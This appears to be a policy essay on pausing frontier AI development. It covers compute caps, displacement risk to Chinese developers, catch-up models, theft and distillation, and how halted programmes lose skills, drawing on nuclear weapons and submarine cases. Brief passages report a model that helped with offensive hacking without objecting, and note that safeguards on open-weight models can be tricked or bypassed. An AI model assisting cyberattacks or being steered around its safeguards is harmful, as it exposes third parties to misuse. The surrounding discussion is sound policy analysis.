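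Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need a data centre to work. As AI takes over more of the research, a cap on research compute will limit the number of researchers as well as their experiments, making research easier to pause. But a rule that covers only large training runs will become weaker, because developers can use their existing models to develop better methods. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even without much larger training runs.

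In the extreme case, AI systems could improve their own software fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion while the amount of compute hardly changed. Davidson explains that many models of this process depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research resources. Each round of improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, and progress fades if it is below 1. If the threefold gain in his example is really 2.5-fold, r falls by about a sixth, so a measured value of 1.2 would become 1.0. Davidson thinks the real correction is probably small and asks companies to publish the data that would settle it. If he is right, a pause that allowed unlimited AI research on existing chips could fail to prevent the intelligence explosion it was meant to delay.

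Regulators could also impose the AI Futures Project's deployment lag, under which companies use only older models for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) slightly favours a compute cap over a lag but says using both would be ideal, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect over the long term.

### What a ban on publication would lose

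The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. After Kaplan's disclosure, the LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) argued that unmonitored clusters might already be big enough, or might be soon. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that whether they are big enough depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods.

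A ban on publishing would keep some methods from people with hidden clusters. Secrecy would also be easier to reverse than publication, as it is with model weights. This is a fairly good reason to hold back the few discoveries that would save the most compute.

A general ban on publication would do much more harm. Researchers would repeat one another's work, and those studying safety would find it harder to build on new results. Universities, which depend on publication, produced seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. A ban also would not stop a company from accumulating its own methods. Regulators would find it harder to set a falling cap on compute, since they would not know how fast methods were improving. Outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used until the company told them.

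Companies could instead show their methods to regulators or auditors in confidence. METR tried something similar when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR's staff see internal evidence but redacted most of what they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers could not check which was right.

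## Whether a pause hands the lead to less cautious developers

A developer that pauses can keep its chips and methods, but its rivals will continue to improve their models. Displacement occurs when development, talent or leadership moves from developers that pause to those that do not.

A pause can hand the lead to less cautious developers in several ways. A rival country may catch up with the one that paused. A rival company may win customers as the paused company's models age. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, so a company that paused alone for longer than that would soon be competing with models anyone can download. Researchers may leave for a company that is still building, and they would have offers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that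 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has bid as much as $1 billion for a single researcher. Work may also move into programmes that the pause does not cover, such as an exempt military laboratory or a hidden data centre.

A pause by one company exposes it to domestic and foreign rivals. A national pause protects each company from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. Under an international pause, the main dangers are secret programmes and countries that refuse to join.

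### When losing the lead makes the world riskier

Losing the lead makes a catastrophe more likely only if the new leader is more dangerous than the old one would have been, though a country or company may also care about its lead for its own sake.

Let R be the risk of catastrophe if nobody pauses, R₁ the risk after a pause in which the cautious developer stays ahead, and R₂ the risk after a pause in which someone else takes over. If R₂ is greater than R₁, the pause increases the overall risk when the probability of displacement is above

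(R − R₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the risk is 20% without a pause, 12% with a pause if less cautious developers don't take the lead, and 30% with a pause if they do. The pause then increases the risk only if they are more than 44% likely to take the lead. If the 30% were 60% instead, that threshold would fall to 17%. If it were 20%, the same as without a pause, the pause would not increase the risk even if they were certain to take the lead.

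If Anthropic paused alone, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose heads both backed Amodei's September proposal. Backing a proposal publicly is easy, but there is no obvious reason to think R₂ would be far above R in this case.

The premise is easier to support for some Chinese developers. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found the model helped with offensive hacking without objecting. By contrast, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, seems harder to hijack or trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. But NIST adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round even good safeguards. If a company that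 publishes its weights took the lead, its caution would therefore not prevent misuse of its models, unless it stopped publishing the weights once it was ahead.

These tests measure how easily people can misuse a model. They reveal little about whether Moonshot or Z.ai would notice that it was losing control of a system, or would stop if it did. So there is fairly good evidence that displacement to China would increase misuse, but only weak evidence that it would make a loss of control more likely.

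Some people worry mainly about who controls the technology. Amodei warned in a September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His concern about authoritarian power would remain even if Chinese developers were as careful as his own company.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

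The gap may have been smaller for much of 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. If the best open-weight models are Chinese, China's average lag this year is at most roughly the four months that Epoch AI gives for open models.

Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3%. These percentages compare performance and don't translate directly into time. When models score close to the maximum on a test, a difference of three points may represent many months of work.

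The size of the gap also depends on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had all but erased the American lead, after it beat the best American models at front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that, of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The gaps that matter most for a pause are probably those in dangerous abilities and AI research. The gaps may also be different between companies' internal models, which outsiders cannot compare.

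It is unclear whether the gap with China is narrowing or widening. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could widen to as much as nine months.

### How a follower catches up with a halted leader

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, which fits the measurements. It estimates that China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because some of China's progress depends on American progress. This dependence comes from diffusion, in which a follower gains from the leader's published, copied or stolen knowledge and models.

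Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a model. The follower's speed is the sum of its own research, a, and diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. In the simplest version, a stays constant. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose that the follower is six units behind and advances by one unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower slows down as it closes the gap, because it has less left to copy. After six months, when it would have caught up at its original speed, it is still 1.9 units behind and moving at less than half that speed. It needs about 12 months in total to catch up.

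Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, uses a scenario with the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calculated the diffusion share that would make them consistent, so the 81% is not independent evidence that catching up would take a year. In the simpler version, the implied diffusion share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

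A follower that relies more on its own research catches up sooner, because progress from that research does not slow as the gap closes. With the same six-month lag, a follower needs 7.6 months to catch up if diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress, and six months if diffusion supplies none. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months.

The main scenario may make the follower too weak, because its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. With Gan's research elasticity of 1/2, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research about a third as fast (√0.1 is 0.32). That speed falls between two of Gan's cases, in which the follower catches up in 7.6 and 9.1 months. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than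 any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones. If China's compute is spread across so many developers, the strongest of them has much less than a tenth of the American total. For a national pause, a catch-up time of eight months to a year seems reasonable.

Selling advanced chips to China could shorten the American lead. Astral Codex Ten cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales could reduce the American advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute can keep pace through its own research and would catch up with a halted leader in six months.

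A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead for much longer. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, this requires spending 0.86% of the leader's compute on capability research. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and spent half of it on research, the leader would need to spend 5%, which is about what the AI Futures Project's second measure leaves for making models more capable. But if the leader moves at the minimum speed, its lead eventually shrinks to almost nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

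### National rules that raise the risk for everyone

Slowing down can make the world more dangerous even if the leader keeps its lead. Gan compares several rules the leader might adopt while the follower races at full speed. In this scenario, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at full speed. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development carries a 75% risk even without a rival.

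| What the leader does | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Of which caused by the follower | Catastrophe, if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
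| Keeps monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |

The last two rules lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, but they raise the global risk, which includes the follower's, above the 80% of an unrestricted race. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are already very capable. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries are running extremely dangerous systems instead of one.

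Gan's results conflict with the AI Futures Project's advice to save most of the delay for late in development, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with safety research. That advice makes sense for a developer with no rival, or for countries that slow down together. If a rival is racing, Gan's results favour spreading the delay out, or pausing early and using the pause for safety research.

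The finding depends on what happens when the first country finishes. In the first column, Gan assumes that this ends the danger from both countries, for example because the leader uses its AI to intervene against the follower. A slow leader therefore gives the follower more time to cause a disaster. In the last column, where nobody intervenes, the risk ceiling is no worse than racing, and the rule about older models is slightly better. But almost every policy leaves a risk above 90%, because the follower goes on to build the same systems with less knowledge of how to control them.

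In that case, the risk depends more on how careful the follower is than on which rule the leader chooses. If the follower learned about safety at the leader's normal rate, the risk after a 12-month pause with safety research would be 62% instead of 94%. If it learned at its usual slower rate but also adopted half of what the leader discovered, the risk would be 47%. A country that expects to be overtaken therefore has a good reason to publish its safety research.

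### Distillation, theft and better security

Nobody has directly measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, but there is some indirect evidence. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute should be worth a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap is much smaller. Copying would help explain the difference, since the blog found no strong evidence that DeepSeek or an earlier Kimi model used compute more efficiently than American models.

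The uneven results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are another clue, since The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at hacking. American companies limit how much their models will help with hacking, so a developer that trained on their outputs might find few good examples. However, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and nobody can train a model that large by copying alone. American companies' recent crackdown on distillation could provide better evidence, but export controls are tightening too, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which is responsible.

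If diffusion is as important as Gan assumes, an American pause would also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down might even increase the American lead. American companies cannot yet keep out spies backed by a foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slow down and spend the time on security, they might reach the same level later but with a larger lead. Better security could help by slowing diffusion. By Gan's figures, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, about twice the gain from halving the growth of the follower's research capacity.

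Gan models diffusion as a steady flow, but stealing a model's weights would close the whole gap at once. A pause gives spies more time to steal the best existing model, so it would improve the leader's position only if security improved. Governments have required little security so far. California's SB 53, which Astral Codex Ten calls the strictest AI cybersecurity law in force, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights.

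### Whether a freeze entrenches the largest companies

Some critics have the opposite worry, that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. The industry was already consolidating. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the supply chain, the economics of AI and the belief that bigger is better all give established firms a clear advantage.

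Whether a pause would make this worse depends on the rule. If nobody may train a model above a certain level of capability, smaller companies can catch up to the leaders but not overtake them. They could then compete on price with models that were just as good. A cap on the share of compute that goes to research would preserve more of the leaders' advantage, because a company with ten times as many chips as its competitor could still do ten times as much research.

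Small companies would also find it harder to pay for compliance. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the safety tests in recent American bills might cost a large developer $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and the same tests would cost a company of that size almost a quarter of its revenue.

A government could exempt smaller companies from a pause, but then they could overtake the ones that had stopped. The more a pause does to keep the leading companies from becoming entrenched, the more it allows others to displace them. One compromise would be to exempt companies only while their models are well below the frontier, so that they could narrow the gap without taking the lead.

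Foreign competition limits how far a national pause could entrench any developer. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) worries that the American bet on frontier models may already be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Customers who built their products on a Chinese open model during a pause might see little reason to switch back to an American one.

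### Whether a leader can regain a lost lead

A leader that falls behind during a pause could recover, because its compute has kept growing. In Gan's main scenario, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it. The leader still reaches top-expert level first, less than four months after it restarts. It has 64 times as much compute as when it stopped, so it can do research eight times as fast. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody left to copy. The leader's hardware overhang also makes a restart more dangerous.

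A stronger follower changes the result. Gan's equations imply that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would finish in about 35 months, before the leader had restarted. After a one-year pause, the leader could still win, since it would finish in month 23. With these inputs, the leader could pause for at most about two and a half years and still win.

That calculation favours the leader in several ways. It assumes that the leader's compute grows as fast as it would have without a pause, and that the follower's grows no faster. China hopes to match American chip production in about ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten, so its compute might grow faster in a long pause. The follower might also use a temporary lead to do something lasting, such as disabling its rival's data centres. A company would find it harder to recover than a country would, because its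 competitors could spend their new revenue renting the chips it needed.

The AI Futures Project relies on a simpler safeguard than recovery. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again before losing the lead. This would work only if the government knew how capable China's unreleased models were and if American companies could restart quickly.

### What coordination changes

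If both countries pause, neither has to give up its position, but in Gan's results this barely changes the risk for a short pause. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses. Coordination helps by allowing a longer pause. If the leader pauses alone, the follower catches up after 12 months, whereas a mutual pause could run for 24 months and reduce the risk to 7%, or for 36 months and reduce it to 2.3%. These figures assume that both sides comply and that the first to finish ends the danger. If both countries instead carried on until they finished, the risk after a 24-month pause would be 79%. The agreement would also become harder to keep over time, because a secret programme could catch up faster as compute grew.

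China's official response to the proposals of September 2026 was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Beijing accused the American executives of using a Cold War playbook. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he wanted to keep the American lead over China.

Guo was responding to an essay that asked for a slowdown while describing a Chinese lead as a grave danger. He objected to confrontation, which leaves open how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally. Campaigners such as PauseAI, which asks for an international treaty, think China would want a pause if other countries were certain to stop too. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is also debating whether it can put safety first, and that American restraint might help the Chinese officials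 who favour caution.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that any of this would be enough. Every major government would have to join, each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and none would want inspectors looking at its best hardware and software. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, the others could not make it stop. But they could restart their own programmes, and Gan's model relies on this threat. It deters cheating only if the others can restart before the cheater gets too far ahead.

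The United States could also pause first and see whether China followed. The AI Futures Project thinks China might, because it also wants AI development to be safe. Even if China needed only eight months to catch up, a four-month American pause would leave the United States up to four months to restart before losing its lead. A two-year pause would need an agreement from the start, or at least a rule that ended it early if China kept going.

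## How halted programmes lose skills and teams

A country's threat to restart can deter cheating only if its developers still know how to build frontier models. Their chips and published methods would survive a pause, but some of the people who trained the last models would find other work and take part of what they knew with them. Losing those skills would slow a restart, which should reassure anyone who fears a sudden one, but it would also make the pause harder to reverse.

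### Knowledge that documents do not hold

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully convey in documents. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would keep a beginner upright. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a 1995 paper he wrote with Graham Spinardi, contrasts this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Widely copied explicit knowledge will survive anything short of social collapse. Tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work together, so it can die out if nobody practises it.

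A halted programme can lose more than tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons. Besides physicists and chemists, it includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money and institutions that can manage a large project. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats permanent disarmament as unmaking a whole system, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of that process.

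A company can replace a machine or a supplier, but someone has to relearn a lost skill. Programmes that stop for years tend to lose people, records, machines and suppliers together, so the total delay after a restart overstates the loss of skill.

### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. A country that wanted the bomb again would still have physics textbooks and old diagrams, but would have to repeat much of the original work.

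The physicists at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos badly underestimated the work needed to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 staff, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the basic nuclear physics was already known, and much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

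The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

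Countries that tried to copy the bomb also found it hard. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken.

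The case of Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, avoids that problem, because Livermore could use the national stock of nuclear material and read the Los Alamos files. However, it had few experienced bomb designers, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the bomb standing. Its first successful test was in March 1955. The comparison is still imperfect, because Livermore had chosen to try new designs instead of copying proven ones.

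The main objection is that rediscovery is easier once people know that something is possible. Before 1945, the German and Soviet governments doubted that an atomic bomb was feasible enough to justify a huge effort. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and later programmes could concentrate on one material and one design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept the objection, and their chronology supports it. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster. China took three years, while the United States took seven.

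They also concede that engineers could bring relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives, and that a crude weapon might need much less skill than a sophisticated one. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The Nth Country Experiment supports this. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but they never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium.

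So a long halt would probably make nuclear weapons slow and expensive to rebuild, but not impossible. The objection is even stronger for AI. A team that restarted development after a pause would know that frontier models were possible and roughly how people had made them, and it could download open-weight models and study them. The Soviet scientists had only a description of the American bomb and could not take a working one apart.

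### Two restarts after a gap

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States stopped making it after producing the last warheads of that generation, then decided in 2000 to start again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Contractors had dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

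The agency planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2% of the warhead programme's estimated cost. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute material and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

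Historical records can mislead engineers who try to restart a halted programme. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 account from Los Alamos, in which engineers used such records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. Their version was purer than the original, but the warhead turned out to need the impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back.

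The agency denied that it had forgotten how to make the material. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties, though it admitted that retirements had made them worse. In a separate commentary, the Center read the auditors' report as blaming poor planning and management at least as much as the loss of trained staff. The dates support that reading, since the plant and the warhead were each a year late. The agency had also moved money away from the pilot plant, where staff could have been practising. Forgetting therefore explains only part of the eight years between the decision to restart and a certified process.

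Britain's Astute submarines were a much larger and more expensive case. Schank and colleagues (2011) studied them for the research organisation RAND in *Learning from Experience*. After designing and building the previous class, the shipyard at Barrow had little submarine work for a long time, and many of its experienced people left. The first Astute entered service in 2010, about five years late, and the first three boats cost over £1 billion more than planned. Lost skill was again only one cause. The yard was also using new design software, and the Ministry of Defence had cut its own technical staff while giving the contractor more responsibility.

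Barrow recovered partly by bringing in experienced people from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept building submarines. A laboratory that had paused alone could likewise hire from its rivals, but after a worldwide pause no laboratory would have staff with recent experience.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists have measured forgetting by tracking how much labour a factory needs per unit. Workers normally need less time as they gain experience. If they need more after output has fallen, the factory may have lost some of its know-how.

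*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated that Lockheed lost 39% of its accumulated production experience each year while building the L-1011 TriStar airliner in the 1970s and early 1980s. It also found that experience with one version of the aircraft only partly carried over to the next. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found far faster forgetting in American wartime shipyards. Its estimate implies that yards lost about 25% of their experience each month and kept only 3% after a year. But *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) reanalysed the shipyards and found much less forgetting.

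Losing experience does not raise costs in proportion. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed by 20%, a common assumption in manufacturing. If a share d of experience disappears each year, then after t years the labour needed rises by a factor of

(1 − d)^(−0.32t)

At Benkard's rate, a factory would need about 17% more labour after one year, 60% more after three years and almost five times as much after ten. At the original shipyard rate, it would need three times as much after one year and 28 times as much after three. Those last figures are hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates.

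Even Benkard's figure is only a rough guide to a pause. The airliner factory and the shipyards kept working throughout, so neither study measured the effects of a complete halt. AI development also depends much less on thousands of people repeating the same physical tasks. The general pattern of small losses in the first year and large ones after a decade probably still holds.

### What an AI laboratory would keep

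AI laboratories can save far more of their work than a weapons plant can. They can store a model's weights, the code and data used to train it, and the training logs. A complete copy also protects against some mistakes like those made with Fogbank. If a model works well partly because of an undocumented quirk in its data, the saved data will include that quirk even if no one knows it matters.

However, the copies may not include the reasons for past decisions. A log may record that someone lowered the learning rate on the fortieth day, but not why, or which alternatives had already failed. Code can also stop working when chips and other software change, so someone would have to maintain it during the pause or repair it afterwards.

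Many skilled staff at AI laboratories would still have work to do during a pause. Engineers would keep running large clusters and finding faults in them, unless the pause also stopped developers from serving existing models. Safety researchers would keep modifying and testing models if the rules left them enough compute. A laboratory that continued this work would be much closer to a shipyard that still repaired submarines but had stopped launching new ones than to an empty shipyard.

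The skill most at risk is training a model at a scale nobody has tried before. Staff have to notice early that a run is going wrong, and judge whether a method that worked in a small experiment will work in a large one. Nuclear weapons designers lost some of this judgement during a three-year halt to testing that began in 1958. Some senior people left, and younger ones came to trust computer models that they could not check against real explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that, after testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how much ageing affected their weapons.

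AI researchers could become overconfident in the same way if they ran only small experiments for several years. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had recovered 97% of a performance gap in a safety research problem, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the company's full-sized models. A pause on large runs might have hidden that failure.

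### When people leave

When one company pauses alone, staff who move to its rivals keep their skills in the industry. If every country paused, staff who left would have nowhere else to build frontier models, so most would go into other kinds of work, as many AI researchers did when funding fell in earlier decades.

Suppose that a fifth of the people who worked on a laboratory's last large run leave each year. After three years 51% remain, and after ten years 11%. A skill that only one person has therefore has about an even chance of surviving three years. If five people share it, the chance that at least one of them remains is 97% after three years and 43% after ten. The real figures could be worse, because colleagues often leave together. Know-how about one particular run, which perhaps two or three people share, would disappear well before general skill in training models.

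The AI industry provides some direct evidence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021 with their experience but without OpenAI's code or models, and Anthropic says it built the first Claude in 2021–2023. OpenAI, which kept the code and models but lost those people, released ChatGPT in late 2022. Both organisations were therefore doing competitive work within about two years of the split. Livermore, which had the documents but few of the people, took a similar time to produce a successful bomb.

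This suggests that a laboratory can recover from losing a large part of its team while the rest of the field stays active. It is weaker evidence about a long international pause, when there would be fewer experienced people to hire. Training a frontier model also took far less compute and coordination in 2022 than it does now. No frontier laboratory has yet halted development for several years, so evidence on pauses that long has to come from other industries.

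### AI systems that remember how to build AI

AI systems could preserve some of the skill that people would lose. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when people would normally have needed two to three days.

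Fixing such failures used to depend heavily on experience. A model that has learned the skill keeps it as long as someone keeps the weights, and a company can copy the model as often as it likes. The skill is still tacit in the sense that nobody has written it down, but unlike the skills of weapons designers and submarine builders, it no longer depends on particular people staying in their jobs.

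Anthropic says that people are still better than Claude at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tested Claude on 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. Because of that selection, the figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

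Relying on AI may also weaken human skills before any pause begins. One Anthropic employee had not written code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. A third regretted that colleagues now ask each other for fewer small favours, which are one way tacit knowledge spreads. If a pause then barred developers from using their strongest models for research, the people who took over the work might be less able to do it without those models than they were in 2024.

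How quickly a laboratory could restart therefore depends heavily on whether the pause lets developers keep their models. If a laboratory could use its models again on the first day after the pause, even a mostly new team could probably restart quickly. If governments had made it delete the weights, the team would first have to rebuild its AI assistants.

### A slower restart and a costlier reversal

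Lost skills would offset part of a hardware overhang, but probably not all of it. In Gan's model, a developer whose compute doubles every six months does research twice as fast after a one-year pause as before it. If lost skills made that research 20% less productive, the developer would still go 1.6 times as fast as before. Productivity would have to fall by half to cancel the overhang. After a three-year pause with compute doubling every nine months, productivity would have to fall by three-quarters.

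A slower restart may be no safer. The people who leave may include those who could recognise a dangerous failure, and an inexperienced team under pressure to catch up could miss it. A pause would help safety most if skill in safety research grew while skill in large training runs faded.

Governments or companies could pay to preserve skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how it preserves, protects and passes on knowledge about weapons, partly through new ways of training staff and a research centre for old records. An AI laboratory could keep a core team together and let it train models below the limit. If the team had 500 specialists costing $2 million each per year, it would cost $1 billion a year, about 0.1% of the industry's annual spending on chips and data centres, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But such a team would let its country restart quickly,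 so other parties to the agreement might object to it or insist on keeping their own.

### What would be gone after months, years or a decade

The estimates below are for an international pause on frontier training in which developers keep their saved work and still serve existing models. They cover the time needed to regain skills and teams, but not delays in obtaining chips or permission.

| Length of pause | What laboratories would probably lose | Time to regain it | How firm the estimate is |
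|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | A few people and some know-how about the last run | Weeks, or perhaps two months | Fairly firm |
| Two to four years | Much of the recent experience of large runs, and some whole teams | Six to 18 months | Uncertain, perhaps wrong by a factor of two |
| Ten years | Most of the original teams and much of the usable tooling | One to four years, or months if strong AI systems do most of the work | Little better than a guess |

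The estimate for a short pause is the most reliable because most people would still be in the same building, doing related work. But it could be much too low for a single company if competitors hired its best people.

The split between OpenAI and Anthropic is the closest comparison for a pause of a few years. Recovery from a pause could take less time than in that case, because laboratories would still have their code, weights and many of their staff. It could also take longer, because frontier training has become more complicated and experienced staff would be more out of practice.

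The upper end of the ten-year estimate comes from the Soviet and British bomb programmes, which took four and five years, and from the delays to the Astute. Those programmes also had to build factories or ships, so four years may be too pessimistic. The lower end depends on how much of the work AI can do by then, and on whether the agreement allows AI to do it. Before any pause, laboratories could narrow the range by asking staff who did not work on their last large run to repeat part of it from the saved records, first with AI help and then without.

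## What the AI winters show about halted research

AI research has twice lost much of its funding and standing, in periods known as AI winters that histories usually place in the 1970s and around 1990. The field recovered, but the winters are mostly a poor test of how AI development would survive a pause, because funders withdrew after the technology disappointed them. Some of the cuts had other causes, though, and the revival of neural networks in 2012 is the closest AI has come to a restart with spare hardware.

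### What a fair test would need

Suppose a government chose half of its AI laboratories by lottery and closed them for five years. Because the choice was random, the two halves should have had similar prospects. The effect of the closure would be the difference between them in staff, papers and working systems, counted until the closed laboratories caught up. Economists look for real events that come close to this, which they call natural experiments.

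The most important difference between the AI winters and a pause is why the research stopped. If a funder gives up on a field because its methods have stopped working, the field will probably stagnate for a while even if it keeps its funding. A slow recovery then reflects both the halt and the failed methods, and their effects are hard to separate. A pause on frontier AI would stop a field that was succeeding, so the field would probably recover faster than it did after the winters.

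### Neural networks after the perceptron

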